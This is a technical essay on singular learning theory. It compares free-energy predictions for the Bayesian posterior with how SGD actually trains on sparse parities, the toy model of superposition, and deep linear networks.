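Some noise appears to help. The networks learned from fewer examples near κ = 0.05 than at lower noise, and the second theory reproduces this. The neighbouring noise levels tested were 0.01 and 0.1, so the helpful range is known only roughly. The posterior itself could favour the parity over memorisation when there is less pressure to fit the labels. Noise could also speed up exploration, which would help in a run of limited length.

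### Whether the runs reached equilibrium

Göring and colleagues treat the trained networks as samples from the posterior. Each run used the whole dataset at every step and lasted at most 7.5 million steps. Their account of the training includes no test of whether the runs had reached equilibrium. One such test would start some runs from random weights and others from weights that already compute the parity, then check whether both groups end with the same distribution of errors.

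Their settings allow a partial check. The step size fell from 0.005 to 0.0005 over the first two million steps, so the total training time, the sum of the step sizes, was at most about 13,000. In any direction that doesn't affect the loss, only weight decay removes an output weight's dependence on its starting value, which takes a time of about 1/(2κ²).

| Noise level κ | Time for an output weight to forget its start | Longest training time |
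|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 13,000 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 13,000 |
| 0.005 | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.0005 | 2 million | 13,000 |

The runs at κ = 0.005, which produced the 9 specialised neurons, were too short by this measure. This isn't necessarily an error, because the initial weights were drawn from the prior and so already had the right distribution in directions the data don't constrain. But at low noise a run can cover only a small part of the posterior, and its result may depend on where it started. The runs at κ = 0.05 and above were long enough by the same measure to lose their dependence on the starting weights, though they may still have missed a region that is hard to reach.

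The match with theory doesn't settle the question, because Göring and colleagues also used Langevin steps to solve the theory's equations, with 512 sample neurons and the same step-size schedule as the networks. A delay that affected both calculations would not appear as a disagreement between them.

The problem is also small, with only 52,360 ways to choose 4 bits out of 35, far fewer than the number of training steps. An experiment of this size can show that noisy training finds the parity from about a thousand examples, but not how the time needed grows with d.

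### The free energy of a near miss

We can see why sampling becomes slow for longer inputs by ignoring the network and considering a posterior over sets of four bits out of 1,000. We group the candidate sets by how many correct bits they contain. A group's free energy is the negative logarithm of its share of the prior, minus whatever it gains from the data.

With 10% of the labels flipped, the correct set gains the same 0.368 nats per example over random labels as before, or about 37 nats from 100 examples. A wrong set's likelihood relative to random labels averages exactly 1 over datasets.

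| Correct bits | Number of sets | Free energy without data | Free energy with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.8 billion | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 657 million | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 million | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3,984 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 24.4 | −12.4 |

The last column rises by 16 nats and then drops by almost 29. The rise reflects only how rare the near misses are, since the expected loss is the same for every wrong set. More examples lower the last row, to about −344 with 1,000 examples, but don't change the average for the other rows. In a single dataset the rise is usually larger, because a few lucky datasets dominate the average for wrong sets.

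Suppose a sampler keeps one set of bits and proposes swapping one bit at each step. If all the wrong sets fit the data equally well, it reaches the correct set about once in 41 billion steps, as often as if it drew a new set at random each time. With real data it may do worse, because it can get stuck on a wrong set that fits by chance.

A network has an advantage over this sampler because its weights vary continuously and the gradient contains the weak signal that makes SGD better than random search. Langevin training can lose that advantage. In Barak and colleagues' simplified product network with k = 4, the data push a relevant weight u up at rate u³ while weight decay pulls it down at rate γu, so the decay is stronger when u is below √γ.

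If the prior gives each weight a variance of 1/d, then γ = Td, and the barrier in U/T is Td². With d = 100 and T = 0.001, the barrier is 10 nats. The solution beyond it is better by about 800 nats, since the lower loss contributes 1,000 and the prior penalty on four weights of size 1 subtracts about 200. Lowering T to 0.0001 reduces the barrier to one nat, but this calculation uses the exact average gradient. With only about d log d examples, random errors in the gradient overwhelm the signal even at zero temperature.

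### The Franz–Parisi criterion

Physicists who study disordered materials use a free energy of this kind, taken as a function of the overlap with a reference configuration, and call it the Franz–Parisi potential. *The Franz–Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics* (Bandeira, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a precise test for whether an algorithm can detect a hidden signal in noise.

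The test draws two candidates independently from the prior and sets a threshold at the overlap that such a pair exceeds with probability e^(−D). It then averages the correlation between the two candidates' likelihood ratios against pure noise, using only pairs below the threshold. If this average stays bounded as the problem grows, the criterion predicts that detection takes more than about e^D time. The reasoning is that the data don't help a learner at low overlaps, so it would have to guess until it reached a region where they do.

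A pair of different parities contributes exactly 1 to the average, and only a pair of identical parities contributes more. Identical pairs have probability 1/C(d, k), so the average is at most 1 for every D below log C(d, k), however many examples there are. The criterion therefore predicts a time of order C(d, k), which is how long exhaustive search takes.

The same calculation applies when the labels are clean, but Gaussian elimination proves the prediction wrong in that case. For a ten-bit parity with d = 1,000, elimination takes about 10^9 operations, even though there are about 10^23 candidate sets. The criterion measures overlap and likelihood but does not account for the algebra that elimination uses.

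Bandeira and colleagues report that their criterion can fail in simple discrete settings. Their main theorems concern a signal with added Gaussian noise, a setting that doesn't include parities. In that setting, they prove that the criterion essentially agrees with low-degree hardness, another standard test, based on whether any low-degree polynomial of the data can detect the signal. They also prove that when a problem is low-degree hard, samplers that move in small steps fail.

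Even for Gaussian noise, the criterion works in one direction only, since an unbounded average doesn't prove that a problem is easy. It also applies to detecting a signal, not recovering it. In one of their examples, a sparse vector hidden in a noisy matrix, the curve has a barrier that suggests recovery is possible but hard, although no method can recover the vector at that noise level.

### What a fast sampler would imply

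A more general argument covers every sampling method and does not rely on free-energy barriers. Suppose an algorithm could quickly draw a network from the posterior for a noisy sparse parity, at a sample size where most of the posterior lies on networks that compute the parity. One draw would be enough to find the hidden bits.

One can test whether a bit is relevant by flipping it in a few random inputs and counting how often the network's answer changes. If the network is right on 99% of inputs, flipping a relevant bit changes the answer at least 98% of the time, and flipping an irrelevant bit changes it at most 2% of the time. With d = 1,000 and 20 inputs per bit, testing every bit takes 40,000 evaluations of the network. The test works at any accuracy above 75%, though less accurate networks need more inputs per bit.

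The sampler doesn't have to be exact, because the learner can check the recovered set on fresh examples and draw again if the check fails.

A fast sampler would therefore solve the noisy sparse parity problem, and the standard conjecture is that no algorithm does so in time d^(o(k)). If the conjecture holds, no choice of optimiser, noise schedule or sampling method can reach this equilibrium quickly for large k. The argument depends on three conditions:

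- The posterior must already favour the parity. With too few examples it stays close to the prior on the hidden bits, and a sample from it reveals little about them. For networks, the sample size at which this changes is still only an estimate.
- The labels must be noisy. Göring and colleagues used clean labels, and in most of their settings they had more examples than input bits, so elimination could have found the answer.
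- The exponent must be allowed to grow. For a fixed k, exhaustive search takes polynomial time.

For small problems, exhaustive search also gets around the barrier. A researcher can use it to find the bits, write down weights that compute their parity, and start Langevin training from those weights. The training then only has to explore the many weight settings that fit the data equally well.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* analyses this later stage at low temperature, starting from weights with zero loss. For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero on both axes, with learning coefficient 1/2 where b = 0 and 1/4 where a = 0. If a run starts on the axis b = 0, the noise in b produces an average drift of −2/a in the other weight. This drift strengthens as a shrinks and carries the run to the axis a = 0, where it stays.

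The general result also suggests that training moves towards regions with lower learning coefficients. It gives a candidate for the limiting motion but doesn't prove that training converges to it, and it excludes ReLU networks because their loss isn't smooth enough. Since the run begins at zero loss, the result describes how free energy could guide training after the network has found the bits.

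## Toy model of superposition: posterior and gradient transitions compared

Comparing the posterior with gradient descent directly requires a network small enough that its posterior can be sampled reliably. The autoencoder that Chen and colleagues studied has only 18 weights in its main version, and later work on free energy and training regularly cites their study.

### Six features in two dimensions

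Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the toy model, the input is a list of six numbers, called features. In each example, one random feature takes a value μ between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The network compresses the list to a point in the plane and then estimates all six numbers from that point.

The weights are six arrows W1, …, W6 in the plane and six biases b1, …, b6. If feature i is active, the network stores it as μWi, and output j is

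σ(μ·(Wi · Wj) + bj),

where σ is the ReLU function. Output i should equal μ, and the other outputs should be zero. Because the ReLU turns negative values into zero, arrows at an angle of 90° or more do not interfere with each other. The plane has room for only four such arrows. A fifth must overlap with its neighbours, but negative biases can suppress most of the interference.

Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the average squared error. With six features, it is 1/18 of a sum with one part for each output. A feature that the network ignores adds 1 to the sum. If two arrows have a positive overlap q = Wi · Wj, and the bias b of an output lies between −q and 0, the interference adds

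(q + b)³ / q.

For example, the best regular pentagon has arrows of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. Neighbouring arrows overlap by 0.423, and the bias reduces the interference with each neighbour from 0.179 to 0.0066. Each of the five features adds 2 × 0.0066 for interference with its two neighbours and 0.034 for the error in reconstructing its own value. Together the five add 0.237 and the ignored sixth feature adds 1, so the loss is 1.237/18 = 0.0687.

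Chen and colleagues proved that such polygons are stationary points, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

| Configuration | Loss | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1111 | about 5.3 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a constant sixth output | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The constant output is 1/12, which is the average value of the sixth feature. It lowers the loss by 1/144.

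For the pentagons and the hexagon, λ is half the number of directions in which a small change raises the loss. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such directions out of 18. In the plain pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without affecting the loss, as long as the sixth output stays off, which leaves 14 directions.

### From pentagon to hexagon in the posterior

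Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, which uses gradients to make long moves through the weights. They used a standard Gaussian prior and ten datasets at each sample size. For each dataset, they ran six chains from random starting points, which together gave 3,000 samples. They classified the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six arrows and the number of positive biases, then inspected clusters to check that they resembled the known polygons.

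The pentagon had the largest share of the posterior at 500 examples and the hexagon at 700. The change came between 600 and 700.

The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its coefficient is higher by 1.5, so the leading-order formula predicts a crossing at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included the prior, which penalises the hexagon's larger weights by a further 2.75. The free energies then cross when

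0.02055·n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. The prior therefore delays the crossing by about a third, even in this tiny model. The formula has other bounded terms that nobody has calculated, so the close match may be partly luck.

The match also depends on whether the squared error is halved. The paper's probability model halves it, but the loss in this calculation does not. Halving it would put the predicted crossing at about 1,300 examples, so the agreement holds only if the sampler used the full squared error.

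The formula gives odds of about 6 to 1 for the pentagon at 500 examples and 6 to 1 for the hexagon at 700. At 1,000 examples the odds for the hexagon are 1,700 to 1, which would leave about two pentagons in 3,000 samples. The run that Chen and colleagues inspected with 1,000 examples still had a visible cluster of pentagons, so the real change may be more gradual.

They repeated the experiment with fewer features. With four, the square has zero loss and dominates the posterior at every sample size, as the theory predicts. With five, the posterior moves from the square to the pentagon as the sample size grows. This change is harder to predict precisely because the loss is not smooth at the square and the theory gives four possible coefficients, from 4 to 5.5. Depending on which applies, the predicted crossing is between about 190 and 380 examples.

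The sampling has limits with both small and large datasets. Below 400 examples, many samples in the six-feature model are far from any known polygon, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the results. At 4,000 examples, the sampler could not reach equilibrium, even though the model has only 18 weights. Most chains started near the pentagon with a constant output and rarely left, so the measured shares depended mainly on where the chains began.

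### Which polygons training visits

For the SGD experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature model on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. In the first experiment, they started each run near a version of the square so that training would pass through high-loss solutions. Some of these squares have dead corners, whose biases are so negative that the outputs never turn on.

Chen and colleagues show eight runs with a transition, including every such run from a set of 30 random seeds. Four of the eight reached the pentagon, and the other four moved only between versions of the square. The longest sequence they report across their experiments is:

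| Configuration, in order | Loss | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Square with one dead corner and two constant outputs | 0.153 | 4.1 |
| Square with one constant output | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon with a constant sixth output | 0.062 | 9.9 |

The second experiment used 400 runs started from posterior samples at n = 100. The plateaus again had the losses of known stationary points, and plateaus with lower loss had higher estimated coefficients. SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon in either experiment.

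Researchers estimate λ at a point in training by running Langevin training from the current weights, with an added force that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They then multiply the average rise in loss by n/log n. The noise raises the loss by the same average amount in each direction where the loss curves upwards, but not in flat directions, so in simple cases the estimate equals half the number of constrained directions. This is the same calculation that gives 7 for the pentagon.

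Near squares with several dead corners, some estimates were negative because the noisy run moved into a region of lower loss. For the estimates in the table, Chen and colleagues adjusted the step size and discarded runs that spent more than 5% of their samples below the starting loss. These values describe the region a run explores before it escapes, so they don't fully resolve Levine's objection that a plateau may lie near a saddle.

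### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

A transition in training occurs when a run moves from near one stationary point to near another without passing a third in between. The hypothesis is that each such transition has a counterpart in the posterior, meaning that at some sample size the region training enters becomes more probable than the region it leaves.

The hypothesis would fail if training moved to a region whose loss, coefficient and bounded terms were all lower, because the free energies would then never cross. Chen and colleagues saw no such move. They conclude that each transition they observed probably has a counterpart in the posterior, except for two moves between squares with several dead corners. For those two, the free energies would cross at such small n that the unknown terms could prevent the crossing.

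The change from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest transition in the posterior, but it doesn't appear in training. This doesn't count against the hypothesis, which is only that transitions in training have counterparts in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that SGD may make this change with a low probability per step. *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, an explainer of their paper, describes transitions that lower the loss and raise λ as the only ones training can make, but a list of observed transitions can't show that others are impossible.

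The hypothesis also doesn't predict when a transition happens in training. The dataset stayed at 1,000 examples throughout, so the posterior did not change while the network moved between polygons. According to the formula, the posterior switches from favouring the plain pentagon to favouring the version with a constant output at about 1,590 examples. At 1,000 examples it favours the plain pentagon by about 30 to 1, and the posterior samples show the same preference. SGD nevertheless moved to the version with the constant output, because it follows the loss, with no penalty for complexity.

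This example also shows that a transition in gradient descent can have a counterpart in the posterior that involves very little probability. The two pentagons change order, but almost none of the posterior is in either of them. At 1,590 examples, by the formula, the hexagon is more than 100 million times as probable as either pentagon.

The two experiments also overlap less than the match at 601 suggests. The move from square to pentagon was common in training, but Chen and colleagues predict its counterpart at about 380 examples, where their samples are hard to classify. The change from pentagon to hexagon was clear in the posterior samples but did not occur under SGD. In the six-feature model, no transition appeared clearly in both experiments.

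### Why training gets further here than on parity

Each feature has its own part of the loss, so learning one feature lowers the loss even if the network ignores the rest, whereas finding only one bit of a parity does not.

The gradient is also easier to follow. Suppose an arrow has length l, its bias is zero and it does not overlap with the others. It adds (1 − l²)² to the sum in the loss formula, and following the gradient gives

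l′ = (2/9)·l·(1 − l²).

The length grows exponentially at first. It takes about 14 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.9, and starting from 0.01 instead adds only about 10. For a four-bit parity, where u′ = u³, learning takes 100 times longer with the same tenfold reduction in the starting weight. The autoencoder's size is also fixed, so there is no growing input length d to weaken the gradient.

This advantage disappears if an output is off. In a pentagon with a strongly negative sixth bias, the sixth output is zero for every input, so no example gives a gradient on that bias. If the sixth output is constant instead, Chen and colleagues calculated that the loss curves upwards in every direction except rotation, so the loss would have to rise before training could reach the hexagon. These two obstacles may explain why SGD never found the solution with the lowest loss, even in such a small network.

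### Tests on other networks

Most later studies do not sample the whole posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute, a "local Bayesian model" with a Gaussian prior centred on the current weights of a training run. Samples from this model describe the area around those weights but cannot show whether the full posterior would favour that area at any sample size.

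In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used local estimates of this kind on two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights, and the other learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient briefly stopped changing. In the language model, the stages matched recognisable changes. The model first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, then learned common longer sequences, and then formed the attention heads that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

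The coefficient fell during some stages, however. If the loss fell at the same time, the leading-order formula gives no crossing in the posterior. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and write that the general connection between Bayesian and network learning "remains to be understood".

Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction for reinforcement learning on a simulated mouse that searches for cheese in a grid, where the cheese is often in the top-left corner. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, taking the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimated coefficients in these three stages were about 28, 126 and 329, while the shortfall from the best possible reward decreased.

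Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these runs to make both transitions as common as possible. With some other settings, training skipped the middle stage. The coefficient also drifted down late in the final stage, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues proved their free-energy formula for a generalised posterior, but the experiment used only local estimates made during training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether that posterior goes through the same stages.

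In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used local estimates of free energy to test whether it also predicts how long a transition takes. The first test trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The time from memorisation to generalisation was only weakly related to the change in estimated free energy. In the second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, even the direction of the relationship depended on how transitions were detected, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

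The idea comes from chemistry, where reaction times depend on the height of the energy barrier between two states. Lakkapragada instead measured the difference in free energy between the two states, and lists a way to estimate the barrier as future work. Two transitions with the same drop in free energy can have very different barriers, so a weak relationship is not surprising.

λ can also change in the opposite direction during grokking. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, networks with quadratic activations move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. If both fit the training data equally well, the leading-order formula gives no crossing between them that could be the antecedent of this move. The paper uses λ to rank the solutions and attributes the timing of the move to the optimiser.

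*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares a theory of the full posterior with networks trained by Adam. The theory describes how copy heads emerge, which are attention heads that copy information from elsewhere in the input. Its predictions agree with training partly because the researchers filtered out runs that got stuck in poor local minima, the runs in which one would expect training and the posterior to differ.

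## Do the cases count against the free-energy account?

The table compares the number of examples that the posterior and training each need, and shows whether the two learn in the same order. The posterior figures for parity, the staircase, the larger leaps and the symmetric target are leading-order estimates for networks of fixed width. The last row is a constructed example.

| Case | Examples the posterior needs | Cost of online SGD | Same order? |
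|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit parity, d = 1,000 | about 60,000 | 10^9 | Only one transition |
| Four-step staircase | at most order d log d | order d | Probably |
| Leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, d = 100 | at most about 32,000 | 10^8 | Probably, but with very different spacing |
| z1 + z2 + z1z3 + z2z4 | at most order d log d | not learned from order d examples | Training stops partway |
| Toy autoencoder, pentagon to hexagon | 600 to 700 | not observed (fixed dataset) | Partly |
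| 3z1z2z3z4 + z5, d = 100 | 97 for the product, 379 for z5 | order d³ for the product, order d for z5 | No |

The free-energy account combines four claims, and the cases bear on each of them differently:

- At sample size n, the posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy.
- Every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior.
- Training makes its transitions in the posterior's order.
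- Free energy predicts when the transitions happen.

### What the posterior favours

If the free energy is exact, the claim about the posterior is true by definition, because a region's free energy is minus the logarithm of its share of the posterior, up to a constant. But the approximation nL + λ log n may be too rough to rank the regions correctly at a given sample size.

The toy autoencoder provides the best evidence for the approximation. Elliott and colleagues say the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to SGD is only a conjecture. Daniel Murfet, who worked on the autoencoder with Chen, was more cautious in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He said that the terms the approximation omits could have prevented the transitions even in a toy system, and that the constant terms mattered at the sample sizes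 his group used.

One omitted term is −(m − 1) log log n, where m is an integer called the multiplicity. At n = 10,000, log n is 9.2 and log log n is 2.2, so a multiplicity of 5 would offset almost one unit of λ. Murfet described the multiplicity in deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together, as rising and falling in larger and larger swings as layers are added.

None of the sparse functions contradicts this first claim. For long inputs, however, the claim rests on estimates, because sampling from the posterior of a noisy parity is probably as hard as finding the parity.

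### Whether each transition has a counterpart

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis requires the free energies of the two regions to cross at some sample size. When a network learns another monomial, its loss falls and it usually has to fix more weights, so λ rises. The transitions on sparse functions therefore meet this requirement.

The test is easy to pass because it does not measure delay. Parity passes even though SGD needs about 17,000 times the number of examples at which the crossing is estimated to occur.

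A transition that lowered both the loss and λ would be a problem for the hypothesis, but the bounded terms could still rescue it. Suppose the loss falls by 0.02 and λ by 1, while the prior penalises the new region by 5 nats. The free energies then cross when

0.02n + log n = 5,

which gives n ≈ 52. To refute the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the bounded terms are too small to produce such a crossing. They have rarely calculated these terms.

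### A target that reverses the order

The claim about order fails for a simple constructed target. Let the label be

y = 3z1z2z3z4 + z5 + noise,

with d = 100 input bits and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. A Bayesian learner considers adding a four-bit product, a single bit, or both. Its prior gives every possible set of four bits the same probability, and likewise every single bit.

Including a term with coefficient c raises the log-likelihood by c²/(2 × 25) nats per example on average. That is 0.18 for the product and 0.02 for z5. Each term has two costs. The learner has to identify the right bits among C(100, 4) = 3.9 million sets or 100 single bits, and it has to estimate one coefficient, which costs ½ log n to leading order. The learner therefore adopts the product when

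0.18n = log C(100, 4) + ½ log n = 15.2 + ½ log n,

and the single bit when

0.02n = log 100 + ½ log n = 4.6 + ½ log n.

The solutions are n ≈ 97 and n ≈ 379. The next table gives the average log odds, in nats, in favour of including each term.

| Examples | Product z1z2z3z4 | Single bit z5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −8.1 | −5.6 |
| 97 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | −3.3 |
| 379 | 50.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 161.4 | 11.9 |

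In a single dataset, the crossings typically differ from these averages by about 33 and 195 examples, which is seldom enough to change their order. The product comes first because it contributes nine times as much evidence per example, while identifying its bits takes only 3.3 times as many nats.

SGD learns the terms in the opposite order. The single bit, z5, has leap 1 and takes order d steps. The product shares no variable with it, so SGD has to find four new variables at once, which takes order d³ steps. The noise and the coefficients change the constants, because the number of steps grows with the label's variance, which is 35, and falls with the square of the coefficient. That suggests about 3,500 steps for z5 and 3.9 million for the product.

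The mean squared error therefore falls from 35 to 34 and stays there for millions of steps before dropping to 25. By the time SGD has learned z5, the Bayesian calculation on the same 3,500 examples already favours the product by about 610 nats.

Both of SGD's transitions still have counterparts in the posterior. Going from no terms to z5 corresponds to the crossing at 379, and adding the product corresponds to the crossing at 97. The antecedent hypothesis therefore holds for this target, even though SGD makes the transitions in the reverse of the posterior's order.

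### How the network's own prior could change this

The calculation assumes that the learner considers only sparse functions and treats all supports as equally likely. A network's prior is a distribution over weights that doesn't favour sparse functions, and the posterior also has to determine the weights on the irrelevant bits.

For a small ReLU network, a rough estimate keeps the order but moves both crossings. Four neurons can compute the product, and with 102 weights each, λ is at most 204. Two neurons that are active on every input can compute z5. Together they give a linear function with 100 coefficients and a constant, so λ is about 50. The leading-order formula then gives

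- n / log n = 204/0.18 for the product, or about 10,500 examples
- n / log n = 50.5/0.02 for z5, or about 25,600 examples

These are roughly 108 and 68 times the earlier figures. The formula puts the product first as long as the product's λ is less than nine times that of z5. Bounded terms could reduce the difference. For example, a prior that makes most input weights small penalises the larger weights that the product requires.

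A very wide network could reverse the posterior's order. In Göring and colleagues' theory of two-layer networks, the infinite-width posterior reduces to kernel regression, which uses fixed features. Kernel regression needs millions of examples to learn most of a four-bit product when d = 100, but only thousands to learn z5 at this noise level. A very wide network's posterior would therefore learn z5 first, as SGD does.

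The example refutes the claim that training always follows the posterior's order, if "the posterior" can mean that of an ideal sparse learner. For an actual network, whether it does so depends on the network's width and prior. The small-network estimate suggests that the order is reversed there too, but only sampling could confirm this.

Starting weights matter for a similar reason. Filan asked Murfet about deep linear networks, where large initial weights keep training close to kernel regression and very small ones produce a sequence of plateaus. Murfet speculated that the constant term in the free energy might explain this difference, since it includes the prior, but he had not worked it out. Even if he is right, the constant term can't explain why two optimisers that start from the same weights take different numbers of steps.

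### Predicting when transitions happen

Two training methods can use the same network, prior and data distribution and still differ greatly in speed. For a four-bit parity with d = 1,000, sign SGD needs about 345 large-batch steps, while ordinary online SGD is expected to need about 10^9 single-example steps. The free energy doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it can't predict either number by itself. It also can't explain by itself when transitions happen during training on a fixed dataset, because the posterior stays the same throughout.

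The weak relationship between free energy and timing that Lakkapragada found on modular addition is also hard to interpret, because the sign of the predicted effect is unclear. In Lakkapragada's formula, the time grows exponentially with the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, so the logarithm of the time should rise with this difference. The fitted line slopes downward, yet Lakkapragada counts that as support.

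A full theory of timing would need to include the height of any barrier and, for cases such as parity, the slope of the path.

### Opposing staircases

In September 2026, Levine posed the open problem of finding a link between the posterior and gradient descent in a system simple enough to solve. The system is a deep linear network W_L…W_1 whose inputs have uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. It is trained by following the exact gradient of half the squared error. Although the network computes a linear function, the loss is not convex in the separate matrices, so training can still go through plateaus.

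The correlation matrix between inputs and outputs splits into independent modes, each with a strength s. Levine cites a result of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for suitably aligned initial weights. For two layers that start in balance, the learned part a of each mode follows

τa′ = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant. If a starts at 0.001, a mode of strength 2 reaches half its final value after 1.9τ, and a mode of strength 1 after 3.5τ. When the times are far enough apart, the loss descends a staircase, with a plateau near a saddle before each mode appears.

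The conjecture is that a measure of complexity climbs a second staircase as the loss descends the first. Chen and colleagues had used the phrase "opposing staircases" for this pattern in their estimates of λ. Levine's problem has three parts:

- define a suitable measure at a saddle, where the ordinary definition of λ fails
- calculate it at the saddle where the network has learned only the k strongest modes
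- prove or refute that it rises with k

Levine suggests one candidate measure, based on the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, either above or below. If this volume shrinks like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, the measure is λ. Levine proposes running the usual estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check.

This candidate runs into difficulty in a network with one weight in each of two layers, where the loss is ½(s − w1w2)². Near the saddle at zero, the loss differs from its saddle value by about s·w1w2. The weights that change it by less than ε fill an area of order ε log(1/ε), so the exponent of ε is 1. At the minimum, the weights with loss below ε form a strip of width about √ε along the curve w1w2 = s, so the exponent is ½. The measure therefore falls as the loss falls, which is the opposite of the conjecture.

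In larger networks, the exponent at a saddle still can't exceed 1. The loss rises in some directions from the saddle and falls in others, so the region around it contains a surface of weights with exactly the saddle's loss. The weights within ε of that loss fill a volume of at least order ε. This measure therefore can't keep increasing from saddle to saddle, and the conjecture probably needs a different one.

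Another possibility is to use the complexity of a narrower network that can learn only k modes. For 100 inputs and 100 outputs, its coefficient at the best solution is ½k(200 − k), which does increase with k, from 99.5 for one mode to 198 for two and 295.5 for three. Lakkapragada's estimates for such networks followed a similar curve, −0.43k² + 87k, where the theory gives −0.5k² + 100k. But these values are for separate networks at their minima, and it isn't clear that they describe a saddle of the full network.

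If the narrower network is a fair substitute, the posterior and training learn the modes in the same order. Each new mode adds nearly the same amount to λ, so the posterior learns the strongest first, as gradient descent does. Their timing still differs. If the output noise has variance 1, a mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2 nats per example. Halving s therefore multiplies n / log n at the crossing by about four, but it less than doubles the training time in the example above.

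A proof that a suitable measure rises at every saddle would strengthen the antecedent hypothesis in at least one model of staged learning. A refutation would hurt the hypothesis more than a proof would help it, because the hypothesis would then lack its main support even where the training path has an exact solution. Murfet told Filan that deep linear networks follow the sequence the theory describes, but that nobody had fully proved this. He added that his group did not yet understand the coefficients away from the global minimum.

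Neither answer would settle the question for parity. Every mode of a deep linear network has its own gradient signal. As the initial weights shrink, the delay before a two-layer network learns a mode grows only logarithmically, whereas the delay for a product of three or more unknown bits grows as a power of the inverse weight scale.

### The case that the gap refutes the account

One conclusion is that free energy doesn't describe trained networks. The size of the gap on parity is one reason to think so. Another is that changing the loss function, the optimiser or the order of the examples can change the amount of training by a power of d, but hardly changes the estimated number of samples the posterior needs. Free energy therefore misses whatever causes the difference in training.

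The theorem of Edelman and colleagues strengthens the argument. If the gradients are noisy enough, no architecture of limited size can find every sparse parity quickly, so the failure doesn't come from a poor choice of network.

The usual reply is that theorists choose parities because they are hard. Real tasks may contain simpler terms that lead to the complex ones, as staircases do, and on staircases training needs about as many samples as the posterior is estimated to need. Murfet also expects large networks to go through transitions in separate parts at different times, though he presented this as a hypothesis. One part could be on a plateau while others keep improving, so a smooth loss curve would not rule out stages. He also said it was unclear whether the theory's transitions matter in very large models.

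However, the presence of simple terms doesn't guarantee that a network will find the important ones. In the reversed example, z5 is easy to learn, but learning it doesn't help the network learn the product. A run that stops after 100,000 steps will probably have learned only z5, which accounts for one tenth of the variance that the inputs can explain. How much the sparse cases matter in practice depends on how often real tasks contain a strong pattern that doesn't reduce the loss when only part of it is learned, and the theorems don't establish how often that happens.

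### The equilibrium defence

Another response is that free energy describes equilibrium, which most training runs never reach. *Phase Transitions in Attention* describes the difference in terms of the order in which two limits are taken. The weights follow the posterior if training time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero. In the opposite order, training becomes pure gradient descent, which can stay in a local minimum forever.

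Suppose the loss has two minima separated by a barrier of height 1. At temperature 0.05, the waiting time includes a factor of e^20, or about 500 million. At temperature 0.01, the factor is e^100, or about 10^43. For any fixed run length, a run with low enough noise stays where it started, even though the equilibrium at that noise level strongly favours the deeper minimum.

For sparse functions, the input length d has a similar effect. If d goes to infinity first, the error on z1 + z1z2z3 never falls below 1. If d is finite, the network can learn the second term with enough training. Both limits are valid, but they describe different situations.

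This defence protects the claim about the posterior but does much less for the claims about training. With a fixed dataset, equilibrium is a single distribution with no stages. The posterior goes through stages only when the sample size n increases and the learner reaches a new equilibrium at each n. Networks go through their stages on the way to equilibrium, so applying the free-energy account to training requires a reason why the two sequences should match. Murfet himself told Filan that the step from one to the other had no rigorous justification.

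Nor is waiting for equilibrium realistic on noisy sparse parities with many relevant bits, if the standard hardness conjecture holds.

### A greedy rule instead

A third view replaces free energy with a local rule. Its best-known version is the low-hanging fruit prior, the 2023 idea that SGD tends to find solutions made of separate parts, even if a more compact solution exists. Each part is easy to find and reduces the loss on its own.

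Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways, both reaching the same final loss. The first uses two mechanisms with 10 parameters each, and each mechanism reduces the loss on its own. The second uses one mechanism with 15 parameters, which reduces the loss only when all 15 are right. If each parameter adds ½ to λ, then λ is 10 for the first solution and 7.5 for the second. With 10,000 examples, the posterior favours the second by about 23 nats, or 10 billion to one.

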